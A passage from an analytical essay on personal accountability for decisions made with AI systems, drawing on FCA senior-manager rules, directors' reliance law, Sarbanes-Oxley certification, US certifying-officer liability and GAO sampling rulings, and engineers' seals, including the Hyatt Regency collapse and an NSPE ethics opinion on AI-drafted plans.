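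The FCA also criticised firms that deployed AI first and arranged its governance later. When risks emerged, these firms had no clear way to raise them or challenge decisions, and the governance they added afterwards left gaps in accountability. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that other firms did not adapt their monitoring as their systems changed. Late governance makes it particularly hard for a manager to show that she took reasonable steps. If nobody recorded how a model performed at launch, she can't easily tell whether it has got worse, and records made after a complaint are poor evidence of what she considered before it.

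BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects. He has a point. "Enough understanding to challenge" could mean an afternoon's briefing or a month's study, and the summaries don't specify how much testing of a vendor's claims is enough. But the poor examples are more useful than the good ones. One of the 18 factors is what the manager knew, or should have known, about regulatory concerns in her area. Since 19 October, a manager who accepts a vendor's claims untested can hardly say she did not know that the FCA objects. It is less clear that copying a good example would protect her, because the FCA leaves firms to judge what is appropriate for each use.

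### Whether a director may rely on software

Company law has dealt with reliance for much longer than bank regulation has. Many large American companies are registered in Delaware, where section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on information from its officers, employees or board committees. It also protects such reliance on any other person, if the company selected that person with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the person's professional or expert competence.

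The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Trans Union's directors approved the sale of the company after a 20-minute oral presentation by its chief executive, with no written analysis of the price. Delaware's Supreme Court held that the presentation was not a report they could rely on, and that they should have asked how he arrived at the price.

Under section 189 of Australia's Corporations Act, a court presumes that a director's reliance on a competent employee or expert was reasonable, but only if the director acted in good faith and independently assessed the information. The director's knowledge of the company and the complexity of its business affect how thorough the assessment must be.

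In the Centro case, *ASIC v Healey* (2011), Australia's Federal Court found that directors had broken their duties by relying on management and auditors to get the company's accounts right. Centro was a group of shopping-centre companies whose 2007 accounts described about A$2 billion of short-term debt as long-term and left out large guarantees. Management had prepared the accounts, and the auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, had missed the errors. The directors said that they had relied on these experts and that the board papers were long and complex. Justice Middleton held that the directors knew enough about Centro's debts to have seen that something was wrong if they had read the accounts carefully, and that a board that receives too much paper can ask for less. The penalties were light. The chief executive paid A$30,000, the chief financial officer was banned from managing companies for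 two years, and the non-executive directors received no penalty beyond a declaration that they had broken the law.

Neither statute was written with software in mind. Australia's list consists of employees, professional advisers, experts, directors, officers and committees of directors, and an AI system is none of these. Delaware's "any other person" can include a company, so directors might rely on a vendor, but the vendor's expertise is in building software, not in judging whether a given acquisition is wise or a given loan is safe. Directors could argue that an AI system's output becomes a company record once it is on file, but by that reasoning any unchecked claim could earn protection if somebody saved it.

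The more natural reading is that directors can rely on a person who vouches for the system. If the bank's head of data science has tested a model and tells the board where it works and where it fails, the directors can rely on her, since evaluating models is within her competence. If she only forwards the model's output, they are relying on the model. In practice, requiring a person gives the directors someone they can question and who can refuse to vouch for something she has not tested.

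A director can lose this protection without being liable. In Delaware, a careless director generally owes damages only for gross negligence, and many companies' charters remove even that liability. An Australian director without the presumption can still try to prove that she took reasonable care. The status of software therefore matters less than whether the directors made any assessment of their own. The PRA also wanted such an assessment from Abarca.

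### Signatures from subordinates

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made American executives certify information that they could not check in person. Congress passed it after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Section 302 requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify each quarterly and annual report. They must state that they have reviewed it, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the controls behind it. Under section 906, an executive who wilfully certifies a false report can be fined up to $5 million and imprisoned for up to 20 years.

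A chief executive cannot check the figures of 200 subsidiaries, so many companies ask the manager of each unit to sign a *sub-certification* confirming that unit's figures. This is useful if it makes a manager admit to a problem, or refuse to sign, before the chief executive signs. But it can also become a way to pass risk down to those managers. If 200 managers sign the same sentence every quarter and none ever reports an exception, the chief executive learns almost nothing from their signatures.

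TSB used a similar arrangement before its migration. Each executive had to answer a set of questions, store the evidence and attest that their part of the bank was ready. According to the PRA, all the attestations were identical except for Abarca's extra paragraph on SABIS. The board could not tell from the identical wording which executives had checked carefully, though all of them may have done so.

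The prosecution of Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, shows how hard it can be to convict the person in charge. Five of the company's former chief financial officers pleaded guilty over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Scrushy was the first chief executive tried for false certification under the Act. He said his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. A judge in a civil case later ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

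Evidence on whether reporting improved is mixed. Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, found that companies' manipulation of profits through accounting estimates rose until the Act and fell after it. But companies then did more to reach their targets through real transactions, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Executives can truthfully certify accounts that report such transactions accurately, so part of the problem may have shifted to conduct that certification does not cover.

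The effect of certification is also hard to separate from other changes at the time. The same Act created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to report on their internal controls, and the scandals had frightened executives. Two studies of share prices looked at certification more directly, using a 2002 order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that made executives of large companies swear to their accounts. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that the market hardly reacted. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that bank shares rose. Investors may have learned more from a signature at a bank because outsiders find it hard to judge a bank's loans. Neither study shows that executives checked their accounts more carefully.

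### A lending system that changes after approval

Suppose the head of lending at a British bank approves an AI system in March. Beforehand, her staff test it on 5,000 past borrowers who repaid their loans, half of them women. The system would have refused 75 of the women and 75 of the men, or 3% of each group. She decides that this is acceptable.

In September the vendor updates the model and states in the release note that accuracy is unchanged. This is true for the 5,000 past borrowers, because the new version would also refuse 150 of them. But 125 of those refused are now women and 25 are men. The refusal rate for creditworthy women has risen from 3% to 5%, while the rate for men has fallen to 1%. If the difference has no good justification, the bank may be discriminating unlawfully, and a monthly report that shows only overall accuracy would not reveal the difference.

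Her tests in March were a reasonable step for the first version, but they provide little evidence about the second. If she received the release note and filed it, she did roughly what Abarca did with SABIS's letter. If the vendor sent no notice, the FCA could ask why the bank had not sought a right to notice, since Mondaq reports that the regulator recommends considering such rights in contracts with key vendors. If she reran the 5,000 cases as soon as she learned of the update, saw the difference and stopped the new version, she would have a strong defence even if that version had already treated some women unfairly.

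The comparison might take a day, whether the system decides 1,000 applications a month or 100,000. But it includes only people the bank had lent to, so it cannot show how the system treats the sort of applicant the bank used to turn away. To check that, she could have loan officers decide a sample of new applications without seeing the system's decisions, and then compare the two.

The records from such a system vary a lot in what they are worth as evidence:

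| Subject | Shows real control | Shows only paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The bank's own test results for a named version, with limits set beforehand | A minute stating that a committee considered and approved the system |
| Vendor's claims | The bank's questions and the vendor's answers about completed tests, including bad results | A certificate, or a contract clause promising compliance |
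| Updates | A comparison of the old and new versions, and a decision to accept, delay or reject | A release note filed without comment |
| Monitoring | Error rates for different groups, and what staff did when one passed its limit | A chart of overall accuracy |
| Human review | How often reviewers disagreed with the system when they could not see its answer | A log showing that staff clicked "reviewed" |
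| Power to stop | The results of a trial in which the bank switched the system off | A policy stating that the manager may switch it off |

The records that show real control all come from checks that could have found a problem, and they show what someone did, or would have done, about it. Even these records can mislead if the limit for acting is too high. If the bank sets the limit for refusing creditworthy women at 10%, a rise to 5% will trigger no action, and the file will show months of passed checks.

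Someone also has to receive the release note. In the lending example, it might go to the technology department, which checks that the new version runs and never tells the head of lending. Addleshaw Goddard asks what should happen to a senior manager who approved a tool but was not responsible for its ongoing performance, or who had only residual involvement in what went wrong. The FCA's *COCON 4.2 Specific guidance on senior manager conduct rules* says that where staff have two reporting lines, there is a greater need to set out each manager's responsibility clearly. The same would help where one department uses software that belongs to another. The bank should record who receives notice of updates and who can reject them, and the head of lending should make sure she has a say.

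### Could a good file replace understanding?

If specialists have produced all the better records in the table, the head of lending might argue that her customers would be just as safe if she knew nothing about the system. She is right about the model's inner workings. An airline's chief executive doesn't need to be able to design a jet engine, and a lending manager who checks refusal rates but can't explain neural networks would be better at her job than one who can explain them but never checks the rates.

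But somebody has to notice when a file leaves the question unanswered. TSB had a structured list of assurance questions, a data room of evidence, and more than 40 reports from outside consultants, yet Abarca did not ask for a letter confirming that the tests were finished. Centro's directors had audited accounts. In both cases, the people in charge could have seen the gap without specialist knowledge. Similarly, the head of lending has to understand that the overall error rate can stay the same while the rates for men and women change a lot. She needs only arithmetic to see this, but if she doesn't, she may accept a report that omits the separate rates.

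Both examples call for some caution because they come from failures. Regulators rarely investigate a manager whose system worked, so nobody knows how many successful projects relied on equally weak assurances. A regulator who knows what went wrong can also find the one question that nobody asked. Managers who expect this will be tempted to record every question they can think of, which may make the important ones harder to find.

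HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports the opposite complaint, from stakeholders who argue that it is unduly burdensome to hold senior managers accountable for AI systems they do not fully understand. The FCA replies that it is reasonable to expect some understanding from them. Whether the standard is too demanding depends largely on what managers would have to understand. If a manager had to explain how a large model reached each decision, nobody could meet the standard, including the engineers who built the model. She would have to reject the system even if it made better decisions than her staff. Suppose that loan officers wrongly refuse 6% of creditworthy applicants and the system wrongly refuses 3%. If she rejected the system, 300 more people would be wrongly refused a loan for every 10,000 creditworthy applicants.

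The FCA's manual sets the standard at what a competent manager would have done, so it does not require the impossible. A more realistic danger is that the standard falls to whatever most managers do. If nearly everyone accepts vendors' assurances, a manager could argue that competent people accept them. An American appeals court rejected a similar argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). It held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried them at the time, but the court said that a whole industry could lag behind what was prudent. The FCA has taken a similar position on AI by listing untested vendor assurances as an area for improvement.

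A standard based on testing would still rule out some products. If a vendor changes its model without notice and won't let the bank compare versions, the head of lending cannot find out whether women are being refused more often than before. She would have good reason to turn that product down, however accurate the vendor says it is.

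## US officials who must repay improper payments

A certifying officer in a US federal agency is personally liable for an improper payment as soon as it goes out, and must repay it unless she persuades someone to excuse her. A British bank manager, by contrast, is liable only if a regulator shows that she failed to take reasonable steps.

The U.S. Code section *Responsibilities and relief from liability of certifying officials* requires a certifying official to repay any payment that was illegal, that went wrong because of an inaccurate certificate, or that was not a legal obligation under the appropriation, the sum Congress voted for a given purpose. A disbursing officer, usually at the Treasury, sends out the money based on the official's certificate.

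### Why the debt falls on a person

Congress first held individuals accountable for public money in 1789, according to JFMIP's *Assuring Accurate and Legal Payments*, a study from around 1980 by a joint programme of GAO, the Treasury and two other agencies. The rules tightened during the nineteenth century, when officials mostly paid in cash and banks were unreliable. Federal employees also owed their jobs to patrons who could usually protect them from dismissal, so personal liability offered another way to hold them to account. Under an 1894 law, a disbursing officer whose voucher the government challenged had to prove that it was proper, recover the money, pay it himself or ask Congress to excuse him.

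In 1933 an executive order moved most civilian disbursement to the Treasury, whose staff were far removed from the purchases they paid for. The order made the agency officials who certified payments accountable for improper certificates, but left the exact division of responsibility unclear. In 1940 the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, recommended putting the liability on the officials in the best position to know the facts, and Congress did so in the Certifying Officers Act of 1941. This makes sense if the certifying officer has the contract, the delivery record and the invoice, but much less sense if she has only a total.

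### How an officer escapes the debt

An officer can ask for relief on either of two grounds. The first is that she relied on official records, did not know the correct information and could not have discovered it by "reasonable diligence and inquiry". The second is that the agency took on the obligation in good faith, no law specifically prohibited the payment and the government received value for it.

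Suppose an officer certifies $40,000 for 40 laptops but the supplier has delivered only 30, so the government overpays by $10,000. If a warehouse clerk recorded 40 and nothing suggested otherwise, the officer has a good claim on the first ground. If the record showed 30 and she never opened it, she probably has no claim on either ground, because checking it would have revealed the shortfall and the government received nothing for the extra $10,000. If all 40 arrived but someone had broken an internal purchasing procedure, she might have a claim on the second ground. She would not have one if a statute barred the agency from buying laptops, however useful they were.

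Now suppose an AI system compared the invoice with the delivery record and wrongly reported that they matched. The officer would find it hard to argue that the AI's report was the official record, because the delivery record itself showed 30. She would have to argue that reasonable diligence did not require her to open the delivery record, perhaps because the system had passed good tests and she had thousands of other invoices to certify.

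In practice, the officer has to show that she was careful, so any uncertainty about why an AI system cleared a payment counts against her. British bankers would have had to do the same under the reversed burden of proof that the UK abandoned.

The legislative and executive branches disagree about who may grant relief. The statute gives this power to the Comptroller General. But the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Comptroller General's Authority to Relieve Disbursing and Certifying Officials From Liability* (1991), concluded that this was unconstitutional, because the Comptroller General is an agent of Congress and cannot decide whether the executive branch should recover money from its own officials. GAO still asserted its authority in 2003. The Treasury Department's training sheet *Job Aid 2* now tells officers to petition their own agencies.

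### Signing for a magnetic tape

By the 1970s many officers were certifying totals. JFMIP examined 36 payment systems in 16 departments and agencies. One officer, a records examiner near the bottom of the federal pay scale, certified 1.2 million payments a month worth $350 million. The officer compared the totals on a detailed list with those on a summary and signed if they agreed. Checking each payment for even ten seconds would have taken more than 3,300 hours a month. The officer did not know that signing meant vouching for the legality of the payments or that it carried any personal liability.

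Other certifying officers in large automated systems told the study team certification took them 15 to 30 minutes a day. JFMIP concluded that certification was often "just a rubber-stamp process" and that officers were usually powerless to question payments. The law had placed liability on the officers when they were in the best position to know whether a payment was proper. After automation, field offices and programmers held that knowledge, but the officers were still liable.

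The study team found more awareness of liability among officers who still examined documents by hand, and thought the threat of liability gave some control there. Military disbursing officers, who had better training, also seemed to feel the threat more. The team relied on visits and interviews and did not compare error rates, so their evidence is only suggestive. But a penalty can't deter someone who has never heard of it, and training is a cheap remedy.

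JFMIP proposed that each agency appoint a System Assurance Officer to tell certifying officers whether they could rely on the payment system. The people in charge of design, data entry and processing would regularly confirm that their parts worked, and could face demotion or dismissal for negligence. If the system became unreliable, the System Assurance Officer would have to certify its payments personally until it was fixed. This rule gives the assurance officer a strong reason to admit problems early and get them repaired. It could also tempt the officer to keep calling a doubtful system reliable, so the proposal added independent audits.

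GAO's later guidance lets officers rely on automated systems but does not change their liability. In a letter to the Pentagon's payment service, *Payment Processing* (2003), GAO wrote that officers must have reason to believe that the key controls are working. They should base this belief on clear procedures with separated duties, effective use of technology, and reviews thorough and frequent enough to show that the controls work. In a similar letter about payments for military household moves, also titled *Payment Processing*, GAO adds that officers need to know the automated systems well enough to carry out their responsibilities.

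### What a sample can reveal

Since 1964 federal law has allowed the head of an agency to have staff examine a statistical sample of vouchers, instead of every one, if this saves money (U.S. Code, *Audits by agencies*). An officer who relies on sampling in good faith is not liable for the vouchers left unexamined, as long as she and the agency head work diligently to recover any bad payments. The Comptroller General can cap the dollar value of vouchers eligible for sampling, and in 2003 the cap was $2,500.

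Suppose an AI system clears 100,000 small vouchers a month. All figures here are invented. The table gives the chance that a random sample contains at least one wrong voucher.

| Wrong vouchers among 100,000 | Sample of 300 | Sample of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 26% | 95% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 14% |

If staff examine 300 vouchers and find nothing wrong, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, which still allows for almost 1,000 wrong payments. To be equally confident that it is below 0.1%, they need to find no errors in about 3,000 vouchers. Neither sample is likely to catch a handful of frauds. The table also assumes that examiners recognise every error they encounter, so they should work from the original documents, not the AI's summary of them.

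Agencies use a cost test to decide whether to sample. If examining a voucher costs $15 and each wrong payment loses $500, checking all 100,000 vouchers would cost $1.5 million. Checking 3,000 would cost $45,000, plus the losses from any wrong payments among the other 97,000. Sampling is cheaper until 3% of those are wrong, at which point the government loses about $1.46 million on 2,910 payments. So the test can favour sampling even when thousands of payments are wrong, and the officer would not have to repay the ones outside the sample. Sampling is sensible for small routine errors, but it would be a poor way to detect an AI system that pays a fraudster every time he uses a particular phrase.

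The officer is also liable only for money that is paid out. If the AI wrongly rejects an eligible applicant, she has nothing to repay. An officer who thinks only of her own risk would prefer a system that refuses too many people, and she could not learn how many it refuses by checking a sample of approved vouchers.

### When GAO said no to a larger sample

The 2003 letter shows how liability can restrain an agency that wants to check less. The Pentagon's payment office in Columbus, Ohio, handled about 78,000 contract vouchers a month, worth $7.2 billion. Software approved about 35,000 of these automatically, and about 120 examiners and supervisors processed the rest. GAO's rules required a full check of every voucher above $2,500, or 55,000 a month. A separate review team, equivalent to 6.5 full-time staff, looked at about 1,500 of them.

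The office wanted to raise the sampling limit to $500,000. The review team would examine every manually processed voucher at or above that amount and a random sample of all other vouchers. It would only sample the vouchers that the software approved, whatever their amount. The office expected to save $4.2 million a year.

GAO refused to approve the sampling plan. The team had found errors in 2,019 of the 15,021 vouchers it had reviewed (13.4%), but it couldn't explain how it had set its sample sizes or chosen the vouchers. It had also counted only the first error on each voucher. As a result, nobody could estimate the losses among the vouchers it hadn't reviewed. GAO suspected that the office had based the sample size on its available staff rather than on how much error the government could accept. It warned that certifying officers who relied on the plan would risk personal liability.

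GAO's refusal may have blocked an improvement because the evidence for it was badly prepared. By the office's own analysis, the review team would have covered 53% of the money under the new plan, compared with 6.5% under the old one. GAO had not tested the payment system itself. Still, someone worried about delegation to AI might want this kind of restraint. The office had to produce sound evidence, not just a promise of lower costs, before its officers could safely stop checking.

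### What the person who confirms the total answers for

The Coast Guard's finance centre asked GAO about a more limited kind of signature. Its certifying officers approved hundreds of invoices a day, one by one. Software then gathered the approved invoices into a file for the Treasury. A certifying officer confirmed that the number of payments and the total amount matched what the Treasury had received, but could not open or change any invoice in the file.

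In *Coast Guard--Electronic Certification Procedures* (2005), GAO decided that the officer who confirmed the totals was liable only for errors in processing the file. Whoever had certified an invoice remained liable for it. This is fair because each person is liable only for what they could examine.

The Coast Guard decision depends on someone having already certified each invoice. If AI replaced those officers and one person still confirmed the totals, the agency would have to choose whom to hold liable. It could treat the final signature as certification of every payment, which would put the officer in the same position as the records examiner with 1.2 million payments. Or it could name someone who answers for the system and has the power to inspect it, stop it and demand changes. If it did neither, nobody would be liable for a wrongly approved invoice under the decision's reasoning.

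GAO has used a more suitable test for finance officers whose subordinates pay out the money. It relieved these officers of liability if they supervised their staff properly, maintained adequate controls and took steps to make sure the controls worked. An officer who signs for an AI system could meet a similar test, but would need more authority than the low-ranking clerks in the JFMIP study had.

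### How much of the loss officers bear

Certifying officers can't be repaying more than a small fraction of the government's improper payments. GAO reported that agencies' estimates of these payments were $45 billion in fiscal year 2004, $38 billion in 2005 and about $42 billion in 2006. The estimate for 2024 was about $162 billion. Even the 2006 figure works out to about $3 million for each of the roughly 14,000 certifying officers that JFMIP counted around 1980. The totals include payments that only lacked paperwork, and many that states or contractors made, so they do not measure what certifying officers owe.

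The statute requires no public count of officers who repay. The number is probably small, because officers can avoid repaying in many ways. The agency can recover the money from whoever received it, or grant the officer relief. It generally has three years to settle an officer's account, and after that it may be unable to collect from her. GAO (1991) let agencies resolve certain losses of up to $3,000 without asking GAO, and GAO (1993) added guidance for agencies on granting relief for some improper payments. The Justice Department can also decline to sue. But a separate law requires the government to withhold the pay of an official who owes it money, so an officer without relief may lose wages before any court hears the case.

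An officer who is unlikely to be punished has less reason to check payments, but she may not know how unlikely punishment is, and petitioning for relief is unpleasant even if it succeeds. Because the debt would ruin most people, some caution is rational even when the chance of having to pay is small.

### Asking before paying

An officer who doubts that a payment is legal can ask for a decision before signing. Congress gave disbursing officers this right in 1894 and certifying officers in 1941. The U.S. Code still requires the Comptroller General to answer, except on some questions that a 1996 law moved to the White House budget office. GAO used to hold that when the law was in doubt, an officer was fully protected only if she asked GAO for a decision and followed it. It also held that the conclusions of her agency's lawyers did not bind her.

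This gave an officer under pressure to sign a good way to say no without accusing her boss of breaking the law. She could say that she needed an answer from GAO, and her boss could not choose who wrote that answer.

The 1991 opinion weakened that protection. The Office of Legal Counsel said officers should take their doubts to their own agency's general counsel, or in difficult cases to the Office itself. If counsel advised that a payment was legal, the Justice Department would not sue the officer to recover it, but it might still sue an officer who had only GAO's approval. This process can give an officer a quick answer, which a lawyer has to put in writing, but the lawyer often works for the same leaders who want the money paid.

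In May 2026 the Trump administration announced a $1.776 billion fund for people who said that the previous administration's Justice Department had wrongly targeted them. The Treasury was to supply the money from the Judgment Fund, which pays legal settlements without a separate vote in Congress. The Treasury's general counsel, Brian Morrissey, resigned the same day. IBTimes UK's *Trump's Treasury Lawyer Resigns in Disgust Over Secret $1.8 Billion Payout Fund* reports that he had not spoken publicly about his reasons, so the "disgust" in the headline is a guess. Morrissey was not a certifying officer, but under the 1991 opinion, a Treasury officer with doubts about the payment would have had to take them to the general counsel's office, which he had just left.

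The Spokesman-Review's *DOJ rejects judge request to certify $1.8 billion fund nixed* reports that a federal judge said in June she would be inclined to end a lawsuit over the fund if three senior officials swore that it would not go ahead. The Justice Department had already given assurances that the plan had been abandoned, but it declined to provide the sworn statements, calling them unnecessary and raising a constitutional objection. That objection may have been sincere. The officials may also have been content to let the department make a promise that they would not make under penalty of perjury. The judge blocked any action on the fund while the case continued.

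Earlier, in January 2025, David Lebryk, the Treasury's most senior career official, left after clashing with Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency over access to the federal payment system. He wasn't a certifying officer either, and neither he nor Morrissey left because of a demand to repay money. Their departures show that senior officials sometimes leave during payment disputes, but they aren't evidence that personal liability makes officials refuse.

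If an AI system approves 10,000 grants on a doubtful reading of the law, the officer can use her right to ask for a legal opinion, and a single opinion can settle the question for all of them without a check of each case. She still has to notice the doubt, which she may not do if she sees only totals. Counsel also can't tell her whether the system reads delivery records correctly. For that she needs test results, and the authority to hold the payments until she gets them.

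## Engineers who seal designs

A US certifying officer can lawfully sign for a payment that other people prepared, but an American engineer generally can't sign a design unless she controlled the work while it was under way. She can face discipline for signing work she didn't control, even if the design is sound.

### What the seal certifies

An engineer's seal is a stamp or digital mark that she puts on drawings, specifications and reports to take responsibility for them. Each US state licenses engineers through its own board, and the boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which drafts model legislation for states to adopt. Under NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), an engineer earns a licence through education, experience and exams, and cannot transfer it. Before she seals anything, she must have *responsible charge* of the engineering work, which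 means "direct control and personal supervision" of it.

The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), a professional association, interprets this strictly. Its *Responsible Charge* says the engineer must take an active part "from conception to completion" and either make the engineering decisions or direct the people who make them. Reviewing drawings after someone else has finished them is not enough.

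States define "responsible charge" differently. The California Business and Professions Code requires independent control and direction of the work, using initiative, skill and independent judgment, and specifies that the phrase does not refer to financial liability. Oregon Administrative Rules' *Responsible Charge* lists acts that show it, such as choosing the method of work, setting quality controls, talking to clients, reviewing calculations and correcting errors. *N.J. Admin. Code § 13:40-9.1* also requires New Jersey engineers to keep records showing that they supervised their subordinates regularly and effectively.

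### Why stamping a sound design is an offence

Engineers call it *plan stamping* when someone seals work she did not direct. This was a misdemeanor in Missouri at the time of the Hyatt Regency collapse described below, and a state rule, *20 CSR 2030-3.060*, still prohibits it. It is an offence even if the design has no flaws. A city official who receives sealed drawings usually can't repeat the calculations, so he relies on the seal as evidence that a qualified person controlled the work. If the engineer who sealed them didn't control it, she has misled him even if the building is safe.

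A rule against plan stamping gives the engineer a different incentive from a penalty for bad results. Suppose that losing her licence would cost her $200,000. If she loses it only when a design turns out to be wrong, and an AI system makes a serious error in one design in 10,000, her expected loss is at most $20 each time she seals a design unread. Now suppose that her board also inspects the records of one project in 200 and revokes her licence if she didn't direct the work. The inspections add an expected loss of $1,000 for each project she doesn't direct, however rarely the AI is wrong. The rule can therefore still deter her as AI improves, while a penalty for errors deters her less.

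That depends on boards looking for plan stamping before anything goes wrong. If they mostly hear about it after a failure, better AI will mean fewer failures and fewer investigations. There seems to be no national count of plan-stamping cases. *Engineering Ethics in Texas*, from PDH-Pro, which sells courses to engineers, lists improper use of the seal among the most common violations in the dozens of cases the Texas board decided in 2024 and 2025. It gives no figure, and even a precise one would include only the engineers the board caught.

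### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell into a crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, examined the debris. Its report, *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (Marshall, Pfrang and colleagues, 1982), traced the failure to the connections between the fourth-floor walkway and the steel rods that held it up.

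The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one. In the original design, six long rods ran from the roof down through both walkways, and each walkway rested on its own nuts on those rods. Havens, the company making the steelwork, found this awkward to fabricate and proposed two sets of shorter rods, one running from the roof to the fourth-floor walkway and the other from the fourth-floor walkway to the second-floor one.

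If each walkway puts one unit of load on each of its connections, the nut under the upper walkway carries one unit in the original design, because the load from the lower walkway goes straight up the rod to the roof. With the shorter rods, the lower walkway hangs from the upper one, so the same nut carries two units. Two people hanging from a rope would have the same problem if the lower one let go and grabbed the other's ankles. The rope would carry the same weight, but the upper person's hands would carry twice as much.

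Marshall and colleagues estimated that the connections in the original design would have had about 60% of the strength expected under the city's building code, which would still have been enough for the load that evening. The connections as built failed under a load equal to 31% of the expected strength. The walkways could barely support their own weight from the day they went up, and about 63 people were on them when they fell.

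Daniel Duncan, the project engineer at the firm G.C.E., was in direct charge of the structural work. Jack Gillum, the firm's president, supervised him and put his seal on the drawings. Duncan later testified that he had meant Havens to design the connections. But the connections looked finished on his drawings, so Havens assumed Duncan had designed them. As a result, neither firm had worked out whether the connections would hold.

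Havens then sent G.C.E. its *shop drawings*, which show in detail how the fabricator will make the steel parts. A technician at G.C.E. noticed the change from one rod to two and asked Duncan about it, and Duncan replied that it was "basically the same as the one rod concept". The firm's procedures called for a detailed check of connections like these, but Duncan didn't do one, and he and Gillum approved the drawings. Duncan also assured an architect that the new arrangement was sound, without having done the calculations. By the time construction went ahead, the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect had all put their review stamps on the shop drawings.

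The firm had another chance when the atrium roof collapsed during construction. The owner paid G.C.E. an extra fee to check the design of the whole atrium, and Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. G.C.E. checked only the roof steel, but reported that it had also checked the walkways and found them satisfactory.

Duncan had been involved for the whole project, as NSPE's definition requires. This helped because the technician knew whom to ask and Duncan had the authority to stop the change, but he still didn't do the calculation. A reviewer with no part in the design might have been more likely to do it, because he wouldn't have had an earlier version in mind that made the new one seem "basically the same". So a fresh reviewer can still add something, even though the engineer in responsible charge is in a good position to catch an error.

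### Whether Gillum could pass on the responsibility

Missouri's licensing board revoked both engineers' licences and the firm's certificate. The Missouri Court of Appeals upheld the revocations in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). The court struck out only one finding, about Gillum's failure to review the atrium design, because the board had not included it in the charges.

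Gillum had argued that fabricators customarily design such connections, and that he couldn't accept responsibility for the shop drawings because he had no authority over the Havens employees who prepared them. The court replied that custom could not override the statute, which gave him a "non-delegable duty" for projects he sealed. He could give the work to someone else, but he remained responsible for it. Under Missouri law, sealing any of the plans made him responsible for the whole engineering project unless he attached a sealed statement disclaiming particular documents, which he had not done.

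Gillum's description of himself as, in effect, a moral crumple zone isn't convincing. He didn't control Havens's staff, but his firm could refuse to approve their drawings, and he could have made sure someone did the calculation first.

The court also rejected an argument about what had caused the collapse, holding that the engineers were subject to discipline "whether or not any collapse subsequently occurred" because they had breached their duty as soon as the faulty design went into the building with their approval. But to revoke a licence, the board had to show gross negligence, which the state's hearing commission defined as "conscious indifference to a professional duty". Once the board had shown that Duncan was grossly negligent, Gillum was answerable too, though the commission also found Gillum grossly negligent himself.

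Missouri had these rules before the hotel opened, but the threat to their licences didn't make Duncan or Gillum check their work. We can't tell from one disaster how many other engineers did check theirs because of the same threat.

An engineer who uses AI would get little help from Gillum's arguments. She couldn't defend herself by saying that the software had designed the connection, or that everyone in the profession now relies on such software. She would also have fewer ways to divide the responsibility. Missouri's current rule allows one licensee to design part of a project for another, with each sealing their own part and disclaiming the rest, but an AI system can't seal a part because it has no licence.

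### NSPE's opinion on AI

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* (Board of Ethical Review Case 24-02) concerns an environmental engineer, Engineer A. A client wanted both a report on a groundwater contaminant and plans for changes to groundwater infrastructure at the same site. Engineer A was strong technically but less confident as a writer, and the mentor who used to review Engineer A's drafts had just retired. Engineer A drafted the report with one AI tool and the plans with another, which was new to the market and unfamiliar to Engineer A.

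Engineer A checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, and then sealed it. Engineer A gave the plans only a cursory review. The client found misaligned dimensions in the plans and noticed that they lacked safety features that local regulations required.

The reviewers reached three conclusions:

- Using AI for the report was partly ethical, because Engineer A was competent and had checked the text. But Engineer A had uploaded the client's private information without permission and had left out the necessary technical citations.
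- Using AI to draft the plans was acceptable in itself, but Engineer A acted unethically by sealing them without maintaining responsible charge.
- Engineer A had no duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it, though engineers should consider doing so when AI plays a large part.

The first conclusion is hard to reconcile with NSPE's definition of responsible charge, under which reviewing a finished document isn't enough. The AI wrote the first draft of the report, and Engineer A did most of her checking afterwards, which the reviewers compared to checking an intern's draft. But she had also observed the site for over a year, gathered the information and refined the prompts, so her involvement went beyond reviewing the draft. The reviewers said an engineer should give the AI guidelines and constraints, as she would an intern, then challenge its recommendations and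 make sure she understands the result.

A drafting tool is only partly comparable to an intern. An intern who doesn't understand a drawing may say so, as the technician at G.C.E. more or less did, but a drafting tool may leave a safety feature out of a plan and give no sign that anything is missing. That is a reason to check the tool's work more closely than an intern's, and the opinion asks for "at least the same level of scrutiny" as human work.

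The opinion is also inconsistent about disclosure. The discussion says that AI shaped the documents so much that the society's code of ethics called for disclosure, but the conclusion finds no obligation to disclose. If engineers follow the conclusion, a client or city official may receive a sealed plan without knowing that AI drafted it, and so have no particular reason to ask how the engineer checked it.

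### What licensing boards now ask for

Regulators have generally allowed engineers to use AI. In 2024 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors advised that its laws and rules do not directly ban AI software, which it treats as a tool. APEGA's *Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), from the regulator in Alberta, Canada, states that engineers' ethical and professional obligations still apply when they use AI. PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), from Newfoundland and Labrador, supports "responsible, transparent, and confident use".

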